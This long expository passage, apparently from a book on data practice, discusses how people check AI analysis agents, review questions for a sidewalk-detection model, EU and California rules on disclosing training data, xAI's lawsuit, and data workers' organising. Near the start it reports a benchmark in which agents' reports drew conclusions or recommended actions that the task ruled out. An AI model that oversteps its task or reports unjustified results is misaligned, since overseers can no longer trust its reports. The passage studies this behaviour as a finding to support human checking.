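*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 22 professional analysts first looked at what the AI had done, and examined the data more closely only when something seemed wrong. This is efficient but would miss errors that looked plausible. Journalists who used the analysis tool in *DataWeave* (2026) regularly inspected its database queries before accepting a result, which they could do because the tool showed its intermediate steps. They interpreted the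 results themselves.

An agent may also carry on when it should stop. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), experts read reports from 32 failed attempts at tasks where the evidence did not justify going ahead. Seventeen reports drew conclusions or recommended actions that the task ruled out. The other 15 left out the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute.

*When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) suggests giving agents work when people can reverse it and inspect its errors. By that standard, an agent could run 50 versions of the sidewalk analysis, but a person should decide beforehand what would count as success. Whoever signs the report should have the agent's instructions and a log of every analysis it ran. With a complete log, an agent's work can be easier to check than a person's, since few people record the analyses they abandon.

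### Questions for the review meeting

Before the transport department approves the sidewalk model, its managers could ask:

- What does the headline number measure? Suppose 300 of the 2,000 test photographs show blocked sidewalks, and the model flags 280 photographs, 220 of them correctly. It is right about 1,860 photographs, which is the reported 93%. But its recall is only 73%, so it misses 80 blocked sidewalks.
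- What is the alternative? A program that called every sidewalk passable would score 85% on those photographs. The managers should also compare the model with whatever wheelchair users rely on now.
- What does each mistake cost, and who pays? Wheelchair users bear the cost of both kinds, so the department should choose the cut-off with them before the engineers tune the model.
- Which examples did anyone remove, and what happens to the score if they go back in? The datasheet should list them.
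- What did we expect before we saw the results? Managers who write this down can't later decide that every surprise is a discovery. They should also say which result would make them reject the model.
- How many analyses did people or agents run, and what instructions did the agents have? The engineers should show the whole range of results, including the worst.
- Who has repeated the work, and who has tried a different reasonable method? *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a language model can give different results from identical instructions, and recommends many runs with models from at least two providers.
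- Who in this room has doubts? People who are reluctant to criticise a colleague may write down an objection if the chair collects comments before the most senior person speaks.
- What small test could prove us wrong? Before wheelchair users try the recommended routes with a helper nearby, the department should name someone with the authority to withdraw the model if they get stuck.

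## Changing data practice through law and labour organising

Most of the remedies described so far are voluntary, and the person who notices a fault often can't apply them. The annotators in Buenos Aires could ask questions, but only the client could change the categories or pay for a second count. Staff at the European credit agency couldn't correct a person's gender in their own database.

People who lack the authority or budget to repair a dataset can look for help outside the project. Legislators can require companies to take care with their data, or at least to disclose where it came from. Workers who produce data can organise and bargain over their working conditions.

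### Europe's data rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its most detailed data rules bind the providers of "high-risk" systems, usually the companies that develop them. These systems include software that screens job applicants and AI inside medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official text as amended in July 2026, covers nearly every stage where the problems described in earlier sections occur.

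| What the provider has to deal with | An earlier case of the problem |
|---|---|
| Assumptions about what the data measure and represent | The hospital software treated spending as a measure of need |
| Where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone first collected them | The transit agency's card records left out riders who paid cash |
| Labelling, cleaning and aggregation | Majority votes can erase the judgement of a small group |
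| Gaps in the data, and how to fill them | Most poaching attacks were missing from the patrol data |

The rule about assumptions is the most promising. If it had applied to the hospital software, the developers would have had to address their use of spending as a measure of need, and a reviewer could have objected before the software scored any patients. But the software provider writes the justification, and a provider that believes spending is a good measure will defend it, so the rule helps only if the reviewer knows enough to disagree.

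The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's summary of the article, which isn't legally binding, omits these qualifications. No large dataset would meet the requirements without them, but they leave a lot to argue about. A sidewalk dataset without winter photographs might be representative enough for Lisbon but not for Helsinki. When annotators disagree because of their standpoints, someone has to decide whose judgement counts before anyone can say which labels are errors.

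None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators had originally planned for the whole act to apply by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the act, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation at national level. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement would be, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai.

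The amendment does make it easier to audit AI systems for bias using sensitive data such as race. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the gap between Black and White patients only because the hospital's records included race, and European law tightly restricts the use of such data. The original act let providers of high-risk systems use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. But the new text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, does not require them to look for bias, so companies whose systems fall outside the high-risk category can still choose not to check.

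### A public summary of what a model learned from

Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, on the European market has had to publish a summary of its training content, even if it gives the model away. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of this summary. The summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but the detail required depends on where the data came from.

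| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the "large" ones, with links where available, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages scraped by the provider | The crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
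| Users' data | Whether the provider used people's prompts or data from its other products, and which products |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced them |
| Anything else, including labels commissioned from people | A description in prose |

The numbers are very coarse. For text, the provider picks one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in that range could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, so at most 33 datasets of each type can qualify. The first city's 10,000 sidewalk photographs would be 0.001% of a collection of a billion images. A provider that trained on them wouldn't have to name them, so a resident whose front steps appear in one couldn't find out from the summary that it was used.

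The list of domain names is similarly biased towards size. An illustrator's personal website with 40 drawings will probably be among the 90% of domains that the provider can leave out. If a big image-sharing site hosts the drawings, its name on the list shows only that the provider took something from it. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary. The list covers only pages that the provider or its contractors scraped. Pages that the provider got from Common Crawl count as part of a public dataset, so the illustrator would have to search Common Crawl separately. Finding the drawings there wouldn't prove that they passed the provider's filters.

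To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not require companies to include the exact mix of sources or how they select their data in their training data summaries. A company could filter its data with a classifier like the one OpenAI built for GPT-3, which tended to favour school newspapers from richer areas, and still comply without mentioning it.

Even so, a summary can help people who study datasets. Until now, outsiders auditing a public dataset mostly had to guess which commercial models were trained on it. If a provider lists CommonPool among its large datasets, readers will know that Hong and colleagues' findings about passports and résumés concern one of that provider's sources. If it lists a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, a journalist can ask why the provider used it.

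Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that it can also evaluate models and restrict access to the market. The Office may check that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the data.

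Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. If they no longer have some of the information, or would find it disproportionately hard to retrieve, they can explain the gap instead. This is reasonable for an old model, but it most benefits the companies that kept the worst records.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler took them as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents such companies and had found the supervision "very cooperative" until then. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. This is good evidence that the office is enforcing the law, but it doesn't show that any provider has changed its data.

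### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California also chose disclosure. Its training data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI available to the public in California, including systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that a developer's summary must address. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kinds of data points, whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, how it cleaned them, and when it collected them.

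The law has no exemption for small companies, and it applies again whenever a developer substantially updates a system. But it sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law in December 2025, two or three days before it took effect. The company calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It argues that California is forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts, that the law's wording is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. California replies that the required summaries are factual product information, like much else companies must disclose, and that xAI hasn't identified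 any trade secret it would have to publish.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues because xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The judge treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely than political speech. xAI appealed, and a federal appeals court heard arguments on 18 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. A win for California would only keep the law in force for now, because no court has yet ruled on the constitutional claims themselves.

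### Do summaries give away trade secrets?

xAI's argument about competition deserves to be taken seriously. The company says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. The experiments on training data make this plausible, because two collections of web text of similar size can produce noticeably different models. A company that has spent millions finding out which sources help has something worth copying.

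CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a campaign group's guide to the case, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This is a fair criticism of xAI's conduct, but a weaker defence of the law than its supporters seem to think, because a company can keep the way it combines materials secret even if all of them came from others. A better defence concerns how much detail companies must disclose. Much of the value probably lies in how a company filters and mixes its sources, and Europe's template explicitly leaves this out.

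The Knight Institute usually defends free speech against governments, but its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state. The brief argues that large technology companies control what people can learn about systems that increasingly shape their lives online, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly on information. This is a good reason to require disclosure, but it doesn't determine how much companies should have to disclose.

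The two main objections to these laws also conflict. If summaries are too coarse for anyone to act on, they can't reveal much. But a state that demanded enough detail to satisfy an illustrator would strengthen xAI's case. One solution is to give different people different information. Europe could make its voluntary request procedure mandatory, so that website owners could find out whether a provider had used their sites, but rivals could not download the whole list. Independent auditors could examine the rest on the company's own computers.

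### One summary, three readers

OpenAI has published a summary to comply with the California law. As Popular AI describes it, the summary groups the data for all of the company's systems by broad source: public material, partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also gives 2018 as the approximate year collection began. xAI's summary, published while the company was fighting the law, uses similarly broad groups.

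To find out why one model handles African American English badly, a researcher needs to know which datasets went into that model, in what proportions, and what the filters removed. Sources grouped across every system don't show this. A European summary would help more, because it must cover specific models and name large public datasets, but it would still leave out the proportions and what the filters removed.

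If a company says only that it trained on "public material", a rights holder learns only that a particular work may have been used, because the term covers nearly everything online. Even going to court may not produce a reliable list. In September 2026, a group of copyright holders facing Meta in court pointed out that it had identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training data. A judge thought it "rather fanciful" that there were no others, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

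An annotator instead wants to know which product the labels ended up in, who commissioned them, and whom to tell about a category that makes no sense. Knowing the product would have helped Ali, who managed the car damage project in Sofia. OpenAI does acknowledge in its summary that human trainers supplied some of the data. But none of California's 12 topics concerns who did the labelling or what they earned, and the European template has room for this only in the prose description of "other" sources. The Commission says the summaries are for rights holders, people whose personal data companies have used, consumers, developers who build on the models, and researchers, but doesn't mention the people who made the labels.

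### Workers who investigate their own workplaces

Some data workers have set out to collect this information themselves. The Data Workers' Inquiry is a research project modelled on a 100-question survey that Karl Marx wrote for workers in 1880. Trained researchers supported 13 inquiries around the world, but the workers chose what to investigate, kept ownership of the results, and could publish under their own names.

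One of the core researchers describes what they found in an essay for Bot Populi. Outsourcing companies make employees sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their work, so workers have trouble organising and the public seldom hears from them. Some migrants would lose their right to stay in the country if they lost the job. On platforms, workers complained of vague instructions, few ways to contact the requester, and mass rejections of finished work. Some received Amazon gift cards instead of money. Content moderators, who check social media posts against a company's rules, said that the strain of meeting targets while looking at disturbing material had driven some of them to drugs.

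The requesters whom Rothschild and colleagues interviewed described rejecting work, while these accounts come from workers who lost pay when their work was rejected. The accounts are good evidence of what can happen to a data worker and why complaints fail, but not of how often this happens, because the researchers invited these workers to join a project that was openly meant to support political action.

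The most important result claimed for the project is that legislators included data work in the definition of platform work in the EU's Platform Work Directive after researchers invited data workers to testify. The testimony may well have helped, though legislators could have included data work anyway. The directive protects people who get jobs through platforms in Europe, but it does little for an employee of an outsourcing company in Nairobi.

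Elsewhere, workers have tried to set up works councils, advocacy groups and mutual support for mental health, mostly in one place at a time. This leaves them vulnerable to relocation, because a company can move labelling to another country far more easily than it can move a factory. The platform Remotasks shut down in Kenya, allegedly in response to workers' organising, and many people there lost their income. Content moderators' unions formed a global alliance in 2025, which could make this tactic harder to use. Workers at Covalen in Dublin went on strike in January 2026.

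How much pressure a strike can exert depends on the kind of data work. If the annotators in India who corrected shoppers' bills had stopped, the client's stores would have noticed within minutes. A team labelling photographs for a dataset due in three months can't cause the same disruption, and its client may have time to hire replacements. The client may also replace people with a language model, which Hakimi and colleagues found to be far cheaper. Annotators with knowledge that a model lacks, like the experts in Chicago who recognised portraits of murdered rappers, have more bargaining power.

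### What happens to demands when workers need data to make them

Workers who want reform usually have to prove that something is wrong, and officials and employers tend to ask for numbers. This can narrow what workers demand. Suppose the sidewalk annotators show that they earn $6 an hour, and the city raises their pay to $12. The city can then treat the whole dispute as closed. But the annotators still can't reject the two-button labelling page, ask what the labels are for, or object to the project, because their figures covered only pay.

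Researchers who support the workers can add to this problem. The essay in Bot Populi warns that academics increasingly cite workers' views to support modest reforms that the workers may not want. Even on this project, conference organisers invited the core researchers, not the workers, to speak about the workers' struggles.

The essay also begins with a weak estimate, that data work accounts for between 4.4% and 12.5% of the world's labour force. The upper figure would be one worker in eight, which is hard to believe unless the definition includes many other kinds of online job. Opening with this estimate could distract from a strong case, because an employer could spend a meeting disputing it instead of discussing the confidentiality agreements.

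Giving up on data would leave workers worse off, since platforms and requesters already hold detailed records and workers usually see only their own. A worker whose last 20 tasks were rejected can't tell whether they made mistakes or the requester's answer key was wrong. If 200 workers compare their records and find that the requester rejected the same answers from nearly all of them, the answer key is probably wrong. Pooled records like these are a form of the "counter-data" that Dalton and Thatcher hoped for in 2014.

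Workers are less likely to end up with narrow demands when they settle their demands first and then decide for themselves what to count. A group that wants a say over instructions can count the questions it sends to the requester and the answers it gets. It can also make demands that need no statistics, such as the right to talk about the job.
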